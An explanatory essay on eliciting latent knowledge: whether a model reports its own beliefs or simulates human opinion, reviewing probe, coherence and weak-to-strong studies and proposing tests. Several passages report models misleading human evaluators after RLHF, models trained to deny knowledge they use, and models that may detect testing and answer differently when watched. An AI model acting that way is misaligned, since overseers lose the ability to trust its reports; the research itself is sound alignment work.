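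Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the largest student learned from the smallest teacher, the median recovery was about 25 percent. Adding a *confidence loss* raised the median to nearly 80 percent. This extra term in the training objective reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels.

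Students did much worse on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person will prefer. They usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Even full recovery wouldn't show that a student was a direct reporter, because the correct answers on this task were people's preferences, and an ideal student would therefore simulate the human raters very well.

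The students also copied mistakes from their teachers. Burns and colleagues found that, without the confidence loss, the rate at which student and teacher gave the same answer was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher gets 60 questions out of 100 right and the student agrees with it on 75, at least 15 of those agreements must be shared mistakes, because at most 60 can be correct answers.

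Students copied more of their teachers' mistakes as training went on. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the reward-model data often rose at first and then fell, before training had used every example once. On the language benchmarks with large gaps, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment would have required the true labels. With the confidence loss, the gain from stopping at the best moment was about 5 points, and the students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes.

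Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for human teachers. Pretraining on human text teaches a model a lot about what people think and say, but nothing in pretraining had taught these students to predict a smaller model.

To see how much this matters, the researchers ran a simplified experiment in which they controlled how easily a student could copy its teacher. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a GPT-4-family model on science questions. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student did little better than the teacher. When the researchers instead trained it on correct labels with random errors added at the teacher's error rate,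 the student did much better than its labels.

They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips. It had removed the random noise and kept the predictable mistakes. This is the result we would expect from the scoring-rule argument, in which the clerk's slips average out and the owner's blind spot remains.

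Fine-tuning on weak labels can make correct answers easier to extract from the student model's internal activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these activations. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy on a set of language tasks. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on weak labels, similar probes averaged 78 percent, compared with 82 percent for models fully fine-tuned on correct labels. This shows that a model's answers can be less accurate than the information in its activations, although training the probes still required correct labels.

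One possible objection is that the students had already read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, so Burns and colleagues also tested an image model pretrained without any labels. Its teacher, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6 percent of the time. The student was right 64.2 percent of the time, closing about 42 percent of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling of 74.9 percent.

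These experiments separate the truth from the teacher's opinion, but they separate the teacher's opinion from the student's belief less clearly, because the ceiling measures how accurate a student can become overall, not what it believed about a particular question.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, asked whether a probe can find the truth in a model that gives wrong answers. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 45 he accepts 78 instead of 68. In another task, Bob takes a region's largest city to be its capital. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 such datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

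They then trained probes on prompts about Alice and applied them to prompts about Bob. A probe could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to output, because the two are the same for Alice. The two differ for Bob, so the probe is in much the same position as the reporter in the vault.

Probes on the middle layers of the network mostly tracked the correct answer. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best method then recovered about 75 percent of the gap, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.53 for probes trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for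 probes trained on the truth in Alice's contexts.

Probes on later layers, which are closer to the output, sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe did. They didn't need to know any correct answers in Bob's contexts to do this, so the method could be useful in practice, though it depends on other models being organized in the same way.

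Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's mistakes without labeled examples of them. They recorded how probes on all the layers responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts that produced unusual responses. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Detection was nearly perfect on most datasets where Bob's answers differed from Alice's, and weaker where the model had not learned Bob's mistakes well. This suggests the detectors were responding to more than the name in the prompt.

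The experiment includes cases where the truth and a simulated character's answer differ, and it clearly separates the two. It also shows that the knowledge was still recoverable, since probes trained on correct labels in Bob's own contexts did almost as well as in Alice's. But the fine-tuning had rewarded each model for giving correct answers half of the time. Training a model only on a mistaken person's judgments would do less to keep the truth in an accessible form. Bob's mistakes also follow short rules, unlike the beliefs of a competent engineer who misses a subtle fault.

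The measurement-tampering benchmark that Fabien Roger and others published in 2023 covers a related problem involving sensors. As Mallen and colleagues describe it, the benchmark trains models on several imperfect indicators of an outcome, then tests whether a probe or a fine-tuned model can predict the outcome itself after learning only from cases in which the indicators were right. Unlike the quirky models, these models receive no training on the true outcome. The benchmark separates a fact from a misleading measurement and does not involve human opinions.

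### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels cause the problem, one could try to do without them. In 2022, Collin Burns and others proposed *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, which looks for a probe whose answers about a statement and its negation fit together. Let *p⁺* be the probe's probability for the statement and *p⁻* its probability for the negation. Training minimizes

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

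The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalizes uncertain answers, because a probe could otherwise make the first term zero by always outputting 0.5.

This formula has no term for the truth. On the night of the fake screen, it would give a lower penalty to a probe that reported the owner's mistaken belief than to one that reported the system's own uncertain posterior. The first probe would give "present" 0.98 and "not present" 0.02, for a penalty of 0.0004. The second would give 0.49 and 0.51, for a penalty of about 0.24.

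CCS did better than plain prompting on ten language datasets, but Sebastian Farquhar and others showed in 2023 that when the prompt described a character's opinion, the CCS probe could end up labeling statements by whether they agreed with that character rather than by whether they were true. The character's opinion is as consistent under negation as the truth is, and it may stand out more clearly in the model's activations. This finding is relevant to distinguishing truth from predicted human opinion.

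Experiments on the quirky models found a similar problem. CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when they trained it on everything, including Bob's contexts. The extra data made CCS less effective, even though its supposed advantage was that it didn't need labels.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method that compares many more answers at once. *Internal coherence maximization*, or ICM, has a pretrained model label a whole dataset so that the labels predict one another. The score for a set of labels *D* is

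$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labels})-\text{contradictions}$$

where *P* comes from the pretrained model and *α* sets the weight of the first term. A contradiction might be two different answers to one math problem that are both labeled correct.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search continues. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

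| Task | Trained on the dataset's labels | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the better reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

These are strong results for a method that uses no labels, but the four tasks differ in what they can show about human simulation. In the task of choosing the better reply, the answer key was a majority vote of four people, so human judgment defined the correct answers. People can check the math solutions, so a model that simulates a careful person would also do well on them.

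The questions about common misconceptions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to test whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A model that simulates the average person should do badly on it. But corrections to these falsehoods are also widely published, so a model that simulates a well-informed person could score highly without reporting its own beliefs.

The gender task is the most informative. It uses pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Five human annotators were right on 60 percent of the test pairs, and their labels on the training examples were 53.8 percent accurate. A simulator of those annotators would also be right about 60 percent of the time, whereas ICM reached about 80 percent. ICM therefore recovered something the model could detect and the annotators mostly couldn't. It's less clear that ICM would work where people share a confident false belief, because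 the model could then score that belief as highly for coherence as the truth.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. The better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model wasn't told this rule. ICM did no better than chance because the model didn't already associate good poems with the sun. The method can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the pretrained model, but has no way to select the particular concept its user has in mind.

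In their largest test, the researchers used ICM to train a reward model and then a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. In an earlier version of the work, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a preference model favored the assistant trained without human labels. Both tests measure how highly another model rated the answers, so they can't show whether an assistant was saying what it believed or what it predicted people would think.

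### Why coherence works, and when it fails

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why such methods succeed. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors. On a logarithmic scale, a highly coherent set of answers has a short description in terms of the pretrained model. Maximizing coherence is therefore a form of regularization, which means preferring simpler solutions to avoid overfitting.

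If this is right, pretraining, not coherence, determines which reporter is easier to learn. As in the odds formula, the reporter with the shorter description has the advantage, and the pretrained model is the language in which the descriptions are written.

Other evidence suggests that ICM's search contributes less than it first seems to. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tested few-shot prompts, which show a model some labeled examples before the question. Prompts with random labels recovered between 53 and 93 percent of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones. Presumably the examples showed the model what kind of task it had, and the model already had the concept it needed. The paper also found that some models fell to 50 to 55 percent accuracy when the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned them on their own new labels. The training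 sets were roughly balanced between true and false, which made conditions easier than they would usually be in practice.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, related probes and several prompting methods, including a less compute-intensive relative of ICM, without some of those favorable conditions. In one experiment, each math problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. A method that always followed the character would therefore have an accuracy of 50 percent.

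Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added the character's opinion. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a character stands out more to the model than punctuation does. This is one of the most relevant recent results for human simulation because it includes many cases of disagreement and the competing signal is somebody's opinion.

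Another experiment used political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. The dataset also recorded each statement's political leaning, which was unrelated to whether it was true. Even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes. A partisan reader might label the statements in a similar way, although political leaning isn't the same as a human's answer.

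Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would give the value judgments middling scores, so nearly all of the variation in scores would come from the math. With every method they tested, math accounted for less than 60 percent of the variation. The scores showed about as much confidence on the value judgments as on the math. Scientist AI's designers want a system to express uncertainty when the data don't settle a question, and none of these methods did so reliably.

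Combining several probes and adding some labeled easy examples each helped in some cases, but neither fixed these problems reliably. The researchers point out that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

### From easy questions to hard ones

*Easy-to-hard generalization* means training a system on questions people can answer correctly and hoping it will answer harder ones in the same way. It directly tests Christiano's naive training strategy if the hard questions include disagreement cases.

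Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. They measured difficulty with a chess website's ratings, which are based on human players' successes and failures. Models trained on puzzles rated 1200 or below often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. These results show a limit on how far skill transfers, but the best move in a puzzle doesn't depend on human opinion, and the test didn't check whether the models were predicting a typical player's mistakes.

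Probes seem to transfer better in larger models. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and used it to detect malicious computer commands. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the methods trained on the commands themselves exceeded 0.75 when 99 or 100 percent of their training examples were safe. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.67.

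The same kind of probe still tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy on the political statements. Simple number comparisons contain no politics, so training a probe on them can't teach it to ignore political leaning. As with correct labels from ordinary nights at the vault, easy examples rule out only the rival interpretations that get those examples wrong.

Mallen and colleagues' test on Bob's hardest questions is more encouraging, because most of the truth remained recoverable even though the test combined harder questions with a character who gave wrong answers. The outcome may differ because the quirky models were trained on correct answers, or because Alice's questions resembled Bob's much more closely than number comparisons resemble political claims.

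### Rewards for approval

Chatbot training usually rewards answers that people approve of. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and others studied one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. According to a summary by Canavan and colleagues, this training can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. The result doesn't show what the models believed, because a model might give a persuasive wrong answer while representing the right one, or might have no clear belief about the question.

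Harris and colleagues tested a small, controlled version of this situation with addition problems and found that describing the evaluator made a model less likely to agree with wrong sums. When they attached the descriptions to the wrong examples, false agreement was 47.6 percent, about the same as without descriptions, so the extra text alone did not cause the improvement. False agreement was already 47.4 percent before any training, so the flawed reward had not created the model's tendency to agree, but it did not reduce that tendency without accurate descriptions.

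False agreement also rose steadily as the researchers described more suggestible evaluators. This is evidence that researchers can steer an evaluation simulator toward the truth on easy sums, but it is not evidence that the model had become a direct reporter.

### Knowledge that a model denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then gave another language model various tools and tested whether it could guess the secret. The most effective tools supplied the opening words of the first model's reply and let that model continue.

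This comes closer than most experiments to testing belief, because the model's other replies show that it uses the information. But the model answers falsely because it was trained to deny the information, not because it predicts what an uninformed person would say. A human simulator has nothing to deny, so if someone wrote the first words of its answer, it could continue with the owner's opinion.

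A different approach is to train a system to translate activations into words. Karvonen and colleagues introduced one example, *activation oracles*, in December 2025. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes these as decoders trained to interpret activations. It instead trains an additional persona inside the model itself, so that the persona has direct access to the model's internal states. Both new kinds of reporter can use information that ordinary answers leave out. But they also learn from examples, so their training has to favor direct translation over a plausible guess about what people would expect to hear. Success on questions with checkable answers wouldn't establish that the training had done this.

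*MechELK* (2026) works on a model's internals without changing its weights. It looks for parts of the network that seem to carry the relevant knowledge, intervenes on them to see whether they affect the answer, and then adjusts the internal state to bring the knowledge out. The paper reports that this identifies latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases in which the model's answer is wrong or evasive. Testing causal effects is an improvement on finding a correlation, but a model can be wrong or evasive for many reasons, and the figure doesn't separate out the cases in which the model was predicting a human's mistaken opinion.

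### Which signals favored which reporter

None of these experiments measured a model's belief independently of the truth. Researchers usually chose questions that the model could plausibly answer and treated the correct answer as its belief. This method is reasonable for one-digit sums, but it can't distinguish honest mistakes from human simulation on questions where the model is unsure or wrong. The last column of the table therefore refers to truth except where researchers had other evidence of what the model knew.

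| Signal or method | What the answers or probes followed | What the test separates |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model's labels | The truth in part, along with some of the teacher's mistakes | Truth from the teacher's opinion |
| The same labels with a confidence loss | More of the truth and fewer copied mistakes on most language tasks | Truth from the teacher's opinion |
| Alice's correct answers, used to train a probe | Mostly the truth in middle layers, sometimes Bob's answers in later ones | Truth from a simulated character's answer |
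| Consistency or coherence without labels | Whatever concept stood out most, which was sometimes a character's opinion | Truth from opinion in a few tests, otherwise only true from false |
| Correct labels on easy questions | The truth, unless something else stood out more | Truth from opinion only where the hard questions include a rival view |
| Human approval | What evaluators found convincing | Truth from approval |
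| Approval with a description of the evaluator | The described evaluator's standard, in six of nine runs | Truth from approval |
| Prompts that begin the model's reply | Information that the model used but denied having | Use of information from denial |

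## How can one test which kind of reporter a system has become?

Suppose the vault's owner buys a finished question-answering system and wants to know which kind of reporter it contains. Both kinds give the same answers to ordinary questions, so only questions they would answer differently provide evidence.

Even a direct reporter will get some disagreement cases wrong, because the system's beliefs can be wrong. Suppose a direct reporter gets 90 percent of these cases right and a human simulator gets 5 percent right. Each right answer then multiplies the odds in favor of the direct reporter by 18, and each wrong answer divides them by 9.5.

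The tester also needs a source for the right answer that the labelers didn't have. A tester who relies on the same video as the labelers will copy their mistakes into the answer key, and the human simulator's answers will all be marked correct. The system needs evidence that the labelers lacked or misread, because without it even a system that reports honestly may give a wrong answer.

### Where disagreement cases come from

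Common misconceptions are the easiest source of test questions, since lists of them already exist. But, as with TruthfulQA, a system that simulates a well-read person would give the published corrections. A system might also learn to answer "no" to anything that sounds like folk wisdom. Testers can catch this by including true claims that sound like myths, such as that bananas are botanically berries.

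One can avoid the problem of published corrections by testing claims that were overturned only after the training cutoff. Suppose doctors consider a drug safe, and a large trial shows otherwise a month after the cutoff. The case is useful only if earlier evidence, such as scattered case reports, already pointed to the harm. Without such evidence, a direct reporter would also call the drug safe.

The training cutoff can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the dates that developers publish with the dates at which a model's knowledge appears to change. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the benchmark detected changes in February 2023 and December 2024. A tester who relies on the wrong date may credit the model with working out a correction that was in its training data. Telling a model to ignore later information is no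 substitute for a real cutoff. According to *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), Lopez-Lira and others found that models recall economic figures from their training data even when told to respect a historical boundary.

Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old text, which could supply many overturned beliefs at once. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. In 1913, nearly all geologists thought the continents had never drifted apart, although naturalists had already described matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. If such a model gave continental drift a substantial probability while predicting that geologists would reject it, it would be distinguishing the fact from geologists' opinion.

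Modern text easily gets into collections of historical texts through library stamps, catalog notes and later editors' remarks. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", and that Talkie-1930, whose data should end in 1930, correctly names the US president of 1936. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a similar model for classical Chinese, mentions a collection of pre-1424 texts in which 19 percent of the documents had an eighteenth-century editorial layer.

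To check their training-data cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed comparatively flat across the centuries. This is good evidence about the collection as a whole, but it can't rule out a single modern sentence about continental drift.

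These models also do much worse than current ones on knowledge questions. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about the past, two versions of Talkie-1930 scored 20 and 23 on such questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. A model that scores this low may have no belief about the continents for a test to detect.

Teaching the model to answer questions with ordinary training examples would bring back modern ideas, so Luo and colleagues built their training answers from words in passages of the period, plus a short list of function words. This limits leakage, but it also trains the model to answer as writers of the time did, which comes close to training a human simulator. To test reporters, developers would instead need correct labels on questions that people in 1913 could judge correctly.

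Developers can also create disagreement cases by withholding information from labelers. They could stage thefts in a real vault, show the labelers only the video, and keep their own record of where the diamond went. This method also lets them change what the labelers know without changing the facts. For the night of the fake screen, they might add to the system's input that the owner has now read the floor sensor and understands it. The direct reporter's answer about the diamond stays at 0.49, while a simulator of the owner moves from 0.98 to 0.49. However, people can stage only the thefts they can think of.

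Testers have the most control when they plant errors in the training labels. Developers might label as "correct" every code snippet that contains a certain memory fault, then ask the system about new snippets with the same fault. They know the right answers and can make as many cases as they like. But they should do this only to a spare copy of the system, because training on these labels rewards it for repeating the error.

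The copy can show how many planted errors it takes before the system repeats them. In the earlier example, each predictable error was worth about 6.6 bits and an exception to direct reporting required 100 bits, so the copy would start repeating errors after about 15 of them. If it still reported directly after hundreds of planted errors, that would be reassuring about careless labeling. It would show less about training on perfect labels, where no errors push the system either way.

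### Asking about the fact and about the opinion

In his 2025 talk, Bengio described factual questions as a way to learn "what the AI really thinks, rather than what a human would say". A tester can check whether the answers do reflect what the AI thinks by using *minimal pairs*, pairs of questions that differ in only one respect. The tester asks for the probability that a claim is true, then for the probability that people say it is. Bengio and colleagues propose such comparisons for any concrete version of Scientist AI, along with tests of paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments (statements that follow from the claim).

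The stone with the laboratory certificate makes a good test item. Five jewelers had copied the certificate and called the stone genuine, but the heat measurement lowered the probability that it was genuine to 0.32. If a sixth jeweler also reads the certificate, with the same 5 percent chance of misreading it, a direct reporter should give a probability of about 0.95 that this jeweler will call the stone genuine. The right-hand column shows a reporter that merges the two questions because it takes "genuine" to mean "what a jeweler would call genuine".

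| Question | Direct reporter | Merged reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Is the stone genuine? | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Will the sixth jeweler call it genuine? | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Is it a real diamond? (paraphrase) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| La pierre est-elle authentique? (translation) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Is the stone a fake? (contradiction) | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Will it scratch glass? (entailment) | at least 0.32 | at least 0.95 |

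The merged reporter passes the paraphrase, translation, contradiction and entailment tests because the jewelers' mistaken beliefs are also coherent. These tests would detect a variable whose meaning changed with the wording, but not one that consistently meant "what jewelers say". The first two questions do reveal the merged reporter, because it returns 0.95 for both.

Translations make a stronger test if the tester chooses claims on which speakers of the two languages disagree. For example, many people in South Korea have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can be fatal. A system that simulates whoever is likely to be speaking would give this claim a higher probability in Korean than in English, while a direct reporter would give it the same probability in both.

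A reporter could produce a gap between the two answers on every item just by learning to give a lower number whenever a question contains the words "is it true", so a gap isn't enough to pass either. The test needs claims of four kinds: true and widely believed, true and widely doubted, false and widely believed, and false and widely doubted. For all four, answers about the fact should depend on whether the claim is true, and answers about opinion should depend on whether people believe it.

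A system can also answer the question about the jeweler as if it were the question about the stone. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested language models on sentences such as "I believe that *p*", where *p* was false. The models often corrected the belief instead of confirming that the speaker held it. A system with this habit might answer 0.32 to both questions. It would show no gap, even though only its answer about the stone would be right. The tester therefore has to check the answer about the stone against an examination of the stone, and the answer about the jeweler against what jewelers say.

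Bengio and colleagues also want to test systems in fields where the training data contain many claims but few observations. Testers will also have the fewest reliable answers to check against in those fields.

### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose a tester assembles 300 independent disagreement cases and the system never gives the human simulator's answer. If it gives such answers at a rate *p* on questions of this kind, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

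$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If a tester checks 300 cases and finds no simulator-like answers, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such answers is below about 1 percent. When no such answers appear, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a bound of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases. A single simulator-like answer among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

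The cases have to be independent. Thirty misconceptions, each worded ten ways, make 300 questions, but if the system treats all wordings of a misconception alike, there are only 30 independent cases and the bound is 9.5 percent. Counting each wording as a separate case is especially tempting with minimal pairs because they have many paraphrases and translations.

Repeated testing also weakens the result. A system with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures in 300 cases. If developers train 20 such systems and test each on its own set of 300 cases, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will show no failures. If they reuse a single set, they may also adjust the system until it handles those particular questions, and then only a new set can test it fairly.

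The bound covers only questions like those in the sample, and the tester can only include questions whose answers somebody can find. Suppose nobody can check 5 percent of the owner's questions. A reporter that simulates people on all of these and answers directly on the rest would pass the test every time, yet its overall rate of simulator-like answers could be nearly 6 percent. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would leave out the same questions.

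The 300 clean answers exclude simulators of the original labelers, which strengthens the reasonable argument from simplicity that a system is unlikely to switch methods exactly where human checking ends. But a simulator of a better-informed evaluator, like the simulator of the security specialist, would pass without switching methods at all. If the tester relies on a hidden second camera, this simulator fails only when a thief fools both cameras.

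A human simulator could pass a staged test by predicting its evaluator well. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that language models can sometimes detect that someone is testing them. A simulator that recognized a staged theft might infer that its evaluator knows where the diamond went, and so report the theft. In ordinary use, it would go back to predicting the answers of an owner who had seen only the video. The test result would then be misleading, even if the system had no intention to deceive. Testers can reduce the risk by making staged nights look as much like ordinary ones as possible.

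### What looking inside could add

Friedl and colleagues note that knowing a system's own model of the world can help predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. If developers could see how the vault system produces its answers, they might learn whether it uses the same method on questions they can't check.

Finding a model of the owner inside the system wouldn't show that its reporter is a human simulator. A direct reporter's world model may contain one too, since it needs one to answer questions about what the owner thinks. Finding an internal signal that matches the truth on known cases, as probes did in the experiments with Alice and Bob, isn't enough either. The signal might instead represent the opinion of a well-informed observer who was right in all of those cases.

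A system's belief about the diamond should differ from its model of the owner's belief in what changes it and what it affects. The system's own belief should change with the floor sensor's reading, even if the owner knows nothing about the sensor, and it should affect predictions about physical events, such as what the camera will show when the screen falls down. The model of the owner's belief should change with the video and affect predictions of what the owner will say or do. It may help explain why the owner is about to call the police, but what the camera will show behind the screen doesn't depend on it.

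Developers would then have to show which of the two variables the reporter uses. They could alter each one separately and check whether the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" changes.

| Change inside the system | Direct reporter's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Raise the system's belief in the diamond to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Lower the modeled owner's belief to 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

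The size and direction of the changes matter. A human simulator that chooses among plausible stories at random, as in the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, would also give answers that vary with the world model's internal state, so someone who checked only whether the answers changed might mistake it for a direct reporter. In a direct reporter, raising the world model's belief that the diamond is present should raise the reported probability by a matching amount, and changing an unrelated belief should have no effect.

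This kind of evidence would also go beyond the accuracy standard that Bengio and colleagues set for Scientist AI. They acknowledge that a network's hidden layers may hold implicit knowledge that its answers don't reveal, and they don't count this as a failure under their definition of epistemic caution. An internal test could find such knowledge even when the system's stated probabilities met the standard.

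Unlike a test of answers, the intervention test doesn't require an answer key. Developers don't have to know where the diamond is to learn whether a reporter depends on the system's belief about it or on the owner's. In principle, they could therefore run the test on questions that no one can check.

But developers would first have to find the right variables for those questions. In the vault, they can identify the system's belief about the diamond by staging thefts and seeing which internal signal follows the diamond's real location. If a theft relies on unknown physics, the system may represent the outcome elsewhere or in a different form, and developers couldn't learn where to look by staging examples. A signal they found using familiar thefts might also represent what a very well-informed guard would believe. To rule this out, they would need evidence that the signal still controls the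 system's physical predictions in the unfamiliar case, including predictions that such a guard would get wrong.
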